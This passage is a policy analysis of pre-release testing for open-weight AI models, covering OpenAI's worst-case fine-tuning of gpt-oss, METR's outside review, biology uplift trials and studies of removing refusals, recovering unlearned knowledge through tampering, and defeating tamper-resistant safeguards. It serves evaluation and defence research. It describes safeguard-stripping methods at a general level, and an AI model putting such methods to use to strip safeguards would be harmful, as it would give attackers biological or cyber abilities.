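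METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers evaluation results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for "High" in biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds written down before the evaluation. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure it had followed, and METR counted the request as only partially addressed.

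Private pre-registration makes it harder for a company's staff to change the thresholds under pressure from a launch date. But outsiders can't check whether the thresholds existed beforehand, whether they were sensible, or how much they affected the decision. OpenAI's two answers leave it unclear whether crossing a threshold would have stopped the release or only triggered a discussion.

There is a fair argument for keeping some judgement in the decision, because tests have faults. The first version of ProtocolQA did, and a model might exceed a threshold by finding leaked answers or stay below it because of a software error. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement of the setting in which people will use the model, the likely attackers, the model's abilities and society's capacity to absorb harm. On their view, the same model could be acceptable in a country that screens orders for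 synthetic DNA and unacceptable in one that doesn't. This is a plausible account of risk, although people can download the weights in both countries. A rule based on holistic judgement would also be very hard to enforce, because an official could almost never show that a developer had judged wrongly.

METR suggests a workable compromise. Ideally, a developer would publish its thresholds and keep them the same across releases. Because new tests keep appearing, METR would also accept regular updates, as long as the public or outside reviewers see them before any evaluation that uses them. A rule could add that a developer may depart from its threshold if it explains why in writing before releasing the weights.

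### From a test score to harm

A threshold fixed in advance is still only a test score, whereas "High" describes what novices could do in the world. For a model's knowledge to cause harm, people have to ask it the right questions, recognise when it is wrong, and physically carry out its advice. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew how much that would help a beginner in a laboratory.

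*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous biology.

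The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed them (5.2 per cent), against 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). One more success in the first group would have made the counts equal. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent, so the trial had much less statistical power than they wanted. They calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference, but much better evidence against the large effect many people expected.

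Other measures tended to favour the models. The group using them did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In growing cells, one of those four tasks, 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a person with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest hindrance or more than a doubling.

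This is useful but limited evidence for a release decision. Participants could use o3, among other models, so the trial fits OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below "High", although the results came out six months after gpt-oss. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and studied only novices. They also didn't fine-tune the models for biology or build special tools around them. Hong and colleagues caution that the results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", which OpenAI's test was meant to measure.

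The models are also old now. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only on the 28th day of the study. The models often gave wrong advice on a task that involved analysing DNA sequences. Participants may not have used the models as well as they could have, since 40 per cent never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

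### Evidence since the laboratory trial

A computer-based trial found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could use language models scored over 17 per cent on a collection of biology questions and coding tasks, compared with about 5 per cent for those who could not. That is a little more than three times the accuracy; the paper's figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. On a long-form virology test, the two groups scored about the same. Together with the laboratory trial, this suggests that a model helps a novice far more with answering questions than with doing the experiment.

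Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up by working in a laboratory, explains only part of the gap, although it is the usual explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the language-model group had requested the right materials for the DNA task and only 12 had succeeded, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had then used the wrong pieces of DNA, and a few the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded.

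Choosing the pieces is done entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that caused these failures, and that older models performed much worse on badly written questions. A repeat of the trial might therefore show a larger effect. The 41 per cent figure should be interpreted cautiously, though, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

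Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills, so an attacker's inexperience is a poor safeguard. The attacker may also have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a threshold that refers only to novices could miss the people whom a model helps most.

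Developers have started to run trials with people. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either an early version of its Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model from Moonshot AI, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. The researchers checked the plans for 14 elements that a successful one would need. This applies the marginal standard directly to human performance, which is better than comparing scores from written tests. But the trial involved no laboratory work, covered one pathogen and was too small to be statistically significant, so a failure to find a difference would prove very little. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage, and nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial with 2026 models.

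Timing is the main difficulty in making such trials a condition of release. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the 2025 trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. The trial took eight weeks of laboratory work, after a team of four had spent more than a year on the project, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, within the seven-figure computing budget of OpenAI's imagined attacker. Righetti thinks the shortage of skilled people is a bigger obstacle than the money.

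Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on written tests in between. Low scores on those tests used to be good evidence that a model was safe, but models now outperform experts on most of them, so developers need the trials to learn what a high score means in practice. He limits the proposal to releases that a company can reverse. If a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards, but for an open-weight model the same finding would come too late.

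Trials of closed models could still help to set the threshold for open ones, as long as open models remain behind. If novices gained little from a closed model with certain scores, a regulator would have some basis for allowing an open-weight model with the same scores. If they gained a lot, the regulator could set the threshold below those scores before an open model reached them. The closed model's developer would have to supply a version that does not refuse requests, and the trial would need to give participants the kind of tools an attacker could add. But open models may catch up. Özcan and colleagues estimated that the best ones were about 15 per cent behind closed models when they wrote, and expected the gap to keep narrowing.

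## Outside review and publication of the results

Developers normally want their models to score well on tests, but in a worst-case fine-tuning test they benefit from a low score, which clears the way for release. A team with a launch date can settle for the data it has, stop training at the first plausible score, and truthfully report that the model stayed below the threshold. A better team that tried for three months and got no further would report much the same score, so readers cannot tell from the score alone how thorough the test was.

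OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its method for gpt-oss: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws. It gave them a draft of its paper, unpublished details of the training data and scaffolds, and a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. OpenAI kept the decision internal. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached "High".

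### What METR could examine and publish

METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to send its public account to OpenAI for approval. METR writes that the approval process did not change its conclusions but led to one material edit. The passage about its request for clear criteria for "High" had originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's early draft and the published paper. OpenAI, which regards its drafts as confidential, asked METR to remove the reference. Readers therefore know that something relevant to the criteria changed between the draft and the final paper, but not what.

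It's awkward that the developer could remove evidence about the thresholds, the one urgent matter on which METR remained dissatisfied, although companies have ordinary reasons to keep drafts private and METR did disclose the edit. A rule could let the developer redact security-sensitive details from a reviewer's report while the official receives the full text.

OpenAI also limited what METR could recommend. Each suggestion had to concern catastrophic risk, either improve the elicitation of dangerous abilities or add an evaluation, and be feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions for mitigations. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

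Fourteen business days is enough time to add training data or rerun a test. OpenAI lists a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, apparently TroubleshootingBench, among its responses to the reviewers. But the period is much too short for a trial with novices in a laboratory, and probably too short for a second large training run that starts from different data. Özcan and colleagues note that OpenAI had already delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, so the launch date could move. A reviewer appointed under a legal rule should be able to say what further work the result needs, even if it would take longer than the developer planned.

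METR made 17 recommendations, marked six as urgent, and considers that OpenAI carried out five of those six. For four of them, OpenAI trained the model on data closer to ProtocolQA, checked that test for errors, stated its assumptions about attackers with few resources, and reported results for a version with refusals removed. The fifth was to chart how scores change with more computing power at test time, in both biology and cybersecurity. METR counts this request as met but credits OpenAI with a chart for only one evaluation. The paper by Wallace and colleagues also plots cybersecurity scores against the number of attempts.

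The sixth request was for the criteria that would make a model "High", which OpenAI kept private. By its own count, OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation, but only two of six on additional evaluations and one of three requests for other information. It did not adopt METR's only suggested mitigation, which METR had rated a low priority.

### How many recommendations OpenAI adopted

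Those figures add up to eight, but METR also writes that OpenAI indicated in its model card that it had incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations. The card gives no separate figure for METR. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and reports acting on 11. The only nine in the card is the number of urgent recommendations OpenAI acted on, out of 12 that reviewers had marked urgent.

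One recommendation may explain the difference between eight and nine. OpenAI lists its clarification of the criteria for "High" among the recommendations it implemented, but METR considers that request only partially addressed and leaves it out of its table. Counting it would bring OpenAI's total of implemented METR recommendations to nine. METR may have gotten that number from OpenAI, which told METR which suggestions it had adopted.

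The other totals are also inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made only five, but if METR marked six of the 12 urgent ones, the others must have marked six. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions that reviewers had rated differently.

None of this suggests concealment, and one recommendation more or less would not change the verdict on gpt-oss. But an official could not verify from these two documents that the developer had answered its reviewers. OpenAI gives public reasons for rejecting only three of the 11 recommendations it did not act on, and METR describes only its six urgent ones in any detail. A numbered list of every recommendation, with the developer's response and reasons, would solve the problem with little effort and also show what the developer had declined.

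All three of the explained refusals concern urgent recommendations:

- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to use a scaffold that makes several attempts and picks the best, in all its evaluations. OpenAI replied that it had done part of this elsewhere and expected little gain from the rest.
- A reviewer wanted to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that the test gave a safety signal that no other test provided.
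- A reviewer proposed counting closed models' refusals as zero, to see how far an open-weight model would fill the gaps for someone whom closed models turn away. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refuse harmless proxy questions, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

The last answer seems fair, though it also shows how little proxy questions can reveal about refusals. The first is weaker because a reviewer who recommends a better scaffold is questioning whether the developer has tried hard enough, which includes questioning its expectation of small gains. OpenAI did have some evidence for that expectation, since a related method had added less than four percentage points in its cybersecurity tests.

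OpenAI's refusal to drop ProtocolQA is harder to judge, since a threshold without that test might well have put o3 above "High". A rule requiring developers to follow all outside advice would be unworkable, because reviewers may disagree. METR asked OpenAI to justify including ProtocolQA, while another reviewer wanted it removed.

### Reading the method and repeating the work

METR could tell from reading OpenAI's method that the training data did not resemble the most important test. A reader can also spot an implausibly small budget for the assumed attacker, a test whose answers are online, or a comparison that treats two models differently.

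Transcripts let a reader see whether the model refused, misunderstood a tool or ran out of time, which scores alone don't show. These failures need different remedies. But the transcripts METR saw came from o4-mini, which may fail in different ways from gpt-oss. METR later read the published paper to judge whether OpenAI had followed its advice on gpt-oss.

Readers can't tell from the method whether the small gain on ProtocolQA was due to the model's limits or to poor training. One reviewer recommended verifying the performance of the fine-tuning, and OpenAI responded by agreeing on the best settings with its own researchers and changing them when necessary. Those researchers probably knew more about the subject than any outsider, but nobody outside the company could confirm that the settings were the best available.

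SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model itself. Testers who can do this may find abilities that the developer's own questions missed, and they don't have to rely on the developer's scoring. But OpenAI had trained the model, so if the training had been half-hearted, SecureBio's results would have been accurate for that model but understated the worst case. SecureBio also advised on the method and supplied some of the tests, which is probably hard to avoid when so few organisations do this work.

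A reviewer could challenge the developer's result directly by doing its own fine-tuning. It would receive the weights before release, choose its own data and scaffold, and try to beat the developer's scores. A clear improvement would prove that the developer had stopped too soon, but a failed attempt would prove much less, since the reviewer might have less skill or money. Officials should therefore use this check to catch weak tests, and should not treat a failed attempt as proof that the model is safe.

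Full replication would be very expensive, and few outside organisations have anything like OpenAI's RL system. But a partial check could take little time and computing power. Wei and colleagues substantially improved a hacking agent in eight hours using one chip, and a reviewer could try similar improvements on a new model within days. For tests that need a large RL system, the reviewer could specify a few training runs, perhaps using its own data set, and have the developer carry them out on the developer's system.

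A reviewer could also test the developer's team by giving it an older model whose abilities after thorough fine-tuning are already known, and seeing how close the team gets to them. A team that falls far short on the old model has probably underestimated the new one too. This would not work well if the team had trained the old model before, but it would cost less than repeating the main test.

Sharing the weights with a reviewer before publication creates a security risk, even if the developer intends to publish them, because the test may show that they should be withheld. The fine-tuned version is also more dangerous than the original. The reviewer would therefore have to work on secured machines, most conveniently the developer's own, with a guarantee that it could report its findings to an official.

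Özcan and colleagues write that OpenAI made its decision "without external oversight". That is too strong if it means that no outsider examined the work, because three did and their advice changed the test. It is right if oversight must include the power to compel an answer or delay a release, since METR had neither power.

### What to publish and what to give only to officials

A published report should let a reader judge how hard the developer tried and how much the fine-tuning changed the model, without showing anyone how to repeat it. These aims conflict mainly over how much to publish about the training method and the model's answers.

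| Subject | Public report | Officials and vetted reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Assumed skill, money, computing power, data, tools and time | Any confidential information about real groups |
| Training effort | General method, computing time spent, number of runs, reason for stopping | Exact settings, harmful data, and how the training rewarded the model |
| Scores before and after | Results for the released version, the version without refusals and the fully trained version, on the same tests | Dangerous questions and the model's answers to them |
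| Baselines | Number and background of the human experts, how their scores were combined, and how rival models were treated | Expert answers that contain dangerous details |
| Uncertainty | Number of questions and attempts, intervals, known shortfalls | Shortfalls that point attackers to a specific improvement |
| Refusals | Refusal rates, separate from wrong answers | Transcripts of harmful requests |
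| Outside review | Reviewer's statement, numbered recommendations and the developer's responses | Unredacted review |
| Modified weights | Nothing | Access on secured machines, without copies |

OpenAI published most of what belongs in the middle column. Its separate scores for the version without refusals are especially useful, and METR had asked for data that distinguished refusals from a lack of ability. It is less clear how much effort OpenAI put into the test. Wallace and colleagues put the imagined attacker's budget in the seven figures but do not state in the main text how much computing time their own runs used. A developer that assumes a $5 million attacker but spends $200,000 on the test has not tested what that attacker could do. Publishing the computing time would let reviewers spot such a gap and would be of almost no use to an attacker.

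Wallace and colleagues considered whether publishing their procedure would teach attackers how to follow it. They argue that the benefits of openness outweigh this concern because they share only high-level details, such as using RL to remove refusals or training the model with a browser. The argument is persuasive for details this general, since an attacker capable of such training would already know the general approach, and other researchers had published ways of removing refusals years earlier.

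The same secrecy protects the developer from criticism. A company can withhold its training settings because they are dangerous, because they are commercially valuable, or because they would show that the attempt was poor, and the public can't tell which. Officials and reviewers should therefore receive the full record even when the developer has good reasons to keep it from the public.

The hardest decision is whether to publish what the testers lacked. Readers need an honest list of these shortfalls to judge the result, but attackers can also use it to decide what to try next. The list that Wallace and colleagues published names broad categories that a competent attacker would think of anyway. If testers found that a particular public data set made the model much more dangerous, it would be better to publish the size of the effect and give the data set's name only to officials. The developer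 would presumably also have to reconsider the release.

A report should also state the exact version of each test. Meta's results below suggest that scores on the multiple-choice and short-answer versions of ProtocolQA differ greatly, so a reader who saw only the test's name could draw a badly wrong conclusion.

### What developers have reported since gpt-oss

A worst-case fine-tuning test counts as reported in the table below only if the developer trained the model towards harmful ability and gave results for the trained version. Refusal rates and jailbreak prompts don't qualify, nor do biology scores for the released version.

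| Model or release | Date | Test reported? | What the developer reported instead, or in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity | Paper, model card and outside review |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | No separate test | Tests of the released version |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba models released within weeks of gpt-oss | 2025 | No comparable evaluation, according to Özcan and colleagues | – |
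| Meta Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | None in the model card | Biology and chemistry scores; cyber and loss-of-control levels inferred |
| Meta Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Not established | Extra safety training |
| Google Gemma | – | Not checked | – |
| NVIDIA Nemotron | – | Not checked | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | – | Not checked | – |
| Moonshot AI Kimi K3 | – | Not checked | – |
| DeepSeek V4 | – | Not checked | – |

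A "not checked" entry is not evidence that a developer ran the test or skipped it. The rows with answers cover only a few companies, so they can't support a claim about the whole industry. They do show that developers don't automatically follow OpenAI's example when they release open-weight models.

Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta derived from its larger Muse Spark and designed to run on consumer hardware. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta explains that the model falls outside the "Frontier AI" category of its safety framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Other developers could easily adopt this reasoning. Meta still assessed the model, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it at moderate risk or lower in all three areas it considers.

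Meta based only the chemical and biological rating on tests of Muse Glimmer itself. It inferred the cybersecurity and loss of control ratings from those of Muse Spark 1.0, reasoning that Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and fine-tuning models, includes the scores in its copy of the card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*. Meta tested Muse Glimmer on six public or outside benchmarks alongside two models of similar size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and the much stronger Kimi K3.

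Kimi K3 had the highest score on all six. Meta concludes that Muse Glimmer is roughly in line with models of its size and strictly weaker than larger open-weight models, so it is unlikely to "materially enable new threats". Meta also ran its own tests on the obstacles that would otherwise stop real attackers, and again rated the risk as moderate or lower.

This is a marginal-risk argument, and a fairly good one for a small model like Muse Glimmer. An attacker with enough money to fine-tune a model would probably start from Kimi K3. But the scores are uneven. On ProtocolQA, which tests the skill that mattered most in OpenAI's assessment, Muse Glimmer scored 80.2 per cent, just below Kimi K3's 81.9 and well above the two similar models (75.8 and 69.1). Meta presumably used the multiple-choice version, so these figures aren't comparable with the 28.2 per cent that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored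 on short answers.

Meta's comparison also assumes that a model that is weaker at release will still be weaker after fine-tuning. This is plausible, and the modest gains from OpenAI's specialised training give it some support, but the card contains no test of it. That is a little odd, since Meta lists the full-precision weights as intended "for fine-tuning and research". Muse Glimmer runs on a single consumer graphics card, so attackers who could never run Kimi K3 at home can use it privately. Even if they know too little about training models to make it more dangerous themselves, they can download a version that somebody else has altered.

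Meta can't make the same argument for Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) announces an 816-billion-parameter model, about 27 times the size of Muse Glimmer, built for coding and longer autonomous tasks. Meta could still compare it with Chinese models, but couldn't point to a stronger American open-weight model.

According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open*, a post on the PyTorch blog mentions extra safety training meant to make the model harder to misuse when people run it without guardrails. That should help against ordinary users who type harmful requests into an unmodified copy. But further training can remove this kind of protection, so the extra safety training is weak evidence about the safety of the version a determined attacker would use.

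## How well developers' tests predict what others achieve

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer trains its model as hard as it can, records a score, and in effect predicts that the attackers it has in mind won't do much better with the same weights. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how far stronger elicitation could raise the scores of gpt-oss, and how easily someone else could achieve the same gains once the model was public. Their experiments partly answered the first question, but the answer to the second depends on what other people do after release.

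The elicitation gap measures how far off the forecast was. For a given actor and date:

gap = the actor's best score by that date − the developer's best score before release

The developer's score and the outside team's score have to come from the same test, marked the same way. If the developer reached 28 per cent and an outside team later gets 35 per cent from the same weights, the gap is 7 points and the developer's result understated what that team could do. If the team gets 24 per cent, the gap is −4 points and the developer's result overstated what the team could do. The same result can easily be too low for an intelligence agency and too high for a hobbyist, so an assessor has to ask which groups it was accurate for.

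### Why a test comes in too low or too high

Outsiders can later get better results than the developer did for several reasons. They can write better scaffolds without owning training hardware. They may have data that the developer lacked, or use further pre-training to put back what the developer filtered out. Falling prices also let them buy more training for the same money. Casper and colleagues call this kind of untapped ability a "capability overhang". They cite research in which a little fine-tuning and more reasoning took a model well beyond its advertised performance, and they consider such overhangs poorly understood in open-weight models.

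The best outside result also tends to rise with the number of teams that try. Suppose twenty outside teams, none more skilled than the developer, each fine-tune a published model, and their scores scatter around the developer's score with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the twenty will be about 5.6 points above the developer's score on average, and the best of a hundred would be about 7.5 points above it. If the luckiest team uploads its version, everyone else can start from it. A developer can reduce this effect by running its own training several times and reporting the best result, but the public can make more attempts.

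A test can also overestimate what others would achieve, because the developer is better at training models than most attackers. OpenAI had its own RL system, internal data sets and material written with biosecurity specialists. Its published scores give a rough idea of how much these advantages helped. After OpenAI had removed the model's refusals and given it a browser, the specialised biology training added 0.3 points on the tacit knowledge test, 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench, 2.6 on ProtocolQA and 4.6 on Gryphon Free Response. An attacker who managed only the first two steps would have come within five points of OpenAI on all four tests.

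OpenAI probably didn't overstate the risk from weaker attackers by much, at least in biology. Its superior resources also provide only a small safety margin. If a better scaffold or data set later adds ten points, the few points that came from OpenAI's expertise won't cover that gain.

### Checking the forecast for gpt-oss

The most direct check would be for an outside team to fine-tune gpt-oss and run OpenAI's evaluations on it. The best-documented outside studies of fine-tuning used other, much smaller models, so their scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

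A biology comparison would be difficult without OpenAI's help. OpenAI has not published the tacit knowledge test or released the fine-tuned weights, and it ran its experiments on a near-final version of the model. An outside team could substitute similar questions, but a five-point difference might then come from the questions rather than the fine-tuning. To check, the team would first have to test the unmodified model on the substitute questions and compare its score with OpenAI's.

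The cybersecurity test would be easier to reproduce. OpenAI took its capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions, so an outside team could rebuild most of the test if it also blocked the websites that publish solutions.

Even if outsiders published such results, the results would probably understate the gap, because academic teams usually have small budgets and a criminal group that did much better than OpenAI would have no reason to announce it.

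Before release, a developer could measure part of the gap by offering a fine-tuning service, through which customers train a model that stays on the developer's servers, and comparing their results with its own best scores. Casper and colleagues discuss such services as one step towards publishing the weights. They note that a developer using a service for this purpose would generally not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. The comparison would miss anyone unwilling to work under observation, and customers could use only the training methods on offer, but the developer would get a real measurement while it could still keep the weights private.

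### Independent tests of other open-weight models

For most open-weight models, developers have published no worst-case fine-tuning results to compare with what others achieve. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a paper released with software for testing models with and without their safeguards, found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly evaluating their models after removing the safeguards. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running an adversarial fine-tuning test before release.

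Governments have begun to test open-weight models themselves, though they do not always alter them. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested the cyber abilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) published the findings on 23 July. Moonshot was then offering the model as a service and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI report no fine-tuning, and they could run only some of their evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

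Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks that involve turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript software into working attacks. It never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target, which the most cyber-capable models reached in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps in order, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

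Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so removing its refusals would probably have changed little. Retraining it for cybersecurity or building better software around it might have changed more, but the assessment does not cover either. The assessment is a useful measurement of the model as released, which a determined attacker could build on.

Averages can be misleading. Kimi K3, for example, completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate were 10 per cent and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried twenty times would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so repeated attempts would be harder against a real company.

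Outsiders' success at removing refusals is much better established. *Guardrails Under Test*, a Combating Terrorism Center commentary on possible terrorist misuse of AI, includes a pilot study that found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on abliterated open-weight models. Any developer can safely predict that outsiders will remove its own model's refusals too. However, the pilot examined what the models were willing to answer and doesn't show how useful the answers were.

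### Recovering what a developer has suppressed

Some developers use a technique called unlearning to try to suppress dangerous knowledge that a model has already learned. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied whether this suppression withstands attacks and whether the success of one kind of attack predicts the success of another. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of potentially dangerous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They saved the model at eight points during each method's training and added one version that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

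They then attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six altered the model's internal activity, deleted some of its weights or fine-tuned it. They measured success on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers are harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

The table gives results for the original model and four of the methods. Each attack column gives the score after the most successful attack of that kind.

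| Model | Biology score (%) | After best prompt attack (%) | After best tampering attack (%) | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

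The unlearned models scored close to guessing, and prompt attacks recovered fairly little of the knowledge. Tampering recovered most of it in three of the four cases and all of it in one. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that the second model knew almost nothing.

Tampering was also a good guide to attacks that the testers had not tried. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. As a harder check, team members affiliated with AISI ran an attack that the rest of the team could not see, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. Some milder forms of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless text, were less powerful, but their results correlated with how well the prompt attacks worked. Adding tampering results to the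 researchers' predictions raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case vulnerability to prompts from 0.77 to 0.83.

This supports testing a fine-tuned version even of a closed model, because the result gives a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might uncover. It doesn't directly show whether one team's fine-tuning predicts what a better team's would achieve, which is what an official needs to know about open weights.

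Still, when the developer has merely hidden some knowledge, the original model's ability seems to set a rough ceiling on what attackers can recover. The attacks on the second model in the table brought it back to 71 per cent, about where it had started, so a better attacker using the same methods would have had little left to recover. A quick, inexpensive test can therefore predict the results of later attacks fairly well if the danger lies in knowledge the model already has. gpt-oss behaved similarly on Gryphon Free Response, where removing its refusals produced most of the gain and everything else added nine points. This reasoning doesn't apply to abilities the model never had, because its original performance doesn't indicate a ceiling for those.

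The study's results warrant caution. All 65 models derive from a single small one, and the eight versions saved from each method resemble one another, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would. When the researchers repeated the experiment on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine models were too few to establish a correlation.

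### Small changes in the set-up

The fourth method in the table held up much better than the others. Its developers concluded in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that it was the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered. In the tests by Che and colleagues, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the protected model's score by more than ten points. But the model also had a conversation score of 1.2 out of 10 and struggled to write fluently, so someone who wanted a useful assistant would have little reason to attack it.

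Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined published defences and found that small changes to the attack, such as reordering the training examples, could overturn the results. They concluded that it is very easy to make a safeguard look more durable than it is, and advised researchers to limit their claims to the attacks they had tested.

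*Representation Noising* (2024) reports the same problem with its developers' own defence, which scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful material so that fine-tuning cannot easily restore it. The defence's success depended on the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. With one seed, it survived three passes through the attacker's data, but with another it failed within a single pass at the same training intensity. The main results came from only one seed. The developers also found a stronger attack that defeated the defence, and they described it in an appendix because they wanted the main comparison to show conditions in which other methods had worked.

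They disclosed all this, which many developers don't do. But an official who read only the main results would have had a much better impression of the defence than one who read the appendix.

These studies measure how durable safeguards are, while a worst-case fine-tuning test measures a model's remaining ability. They are still relevant because a researcher with a new defence and a company with a model to launch both benefit when the attack fails. Other teams have repeated enough of the research on defences to show the effect of this incentive, and they have usually found less resistance than the inventors reported.

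Nobody knows whether developers' worst-case tests are off by as much. There is some reason to expect a smaller error, because OpenAI tried supervised training and extra attempts as well as RL, and took outside advice before it finished. But a single failed attempt to make a model more dangerous deserves as much suspicion as a single successful defence. Developers should vary the seeds, data and training settings, and report the highest score as well as the average.

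The tester must also check that the model is still usable after the attack, as OpenAI did with GPQA. *TamperBench* includes tests of general ability alongside its measures of harmfulness for this purpose.

### Knowledge that the model never learned

A model is more likely to stay ignorant of a dangerous subject if developers filter that subject out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to dangerous biology removed. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words, about 8.4 per cent of the documents used in the main stage of training. They detected no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

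The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back to the models. In each of four training runs, the model went through a collection of biology papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models remained substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, whereas most earlier defences had failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not bring back the biology, although it quickly undid the unlearning methods included for comparison.

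This is the strongest evidence so far that a developer can change a model before release in ways that outsiders will struggle to reverse. If a model truly lacks the knowledge, a tester's failure to bring it out is more likely to reflect the model than the tester's skill, so the test is a better guide to what others could achieve.

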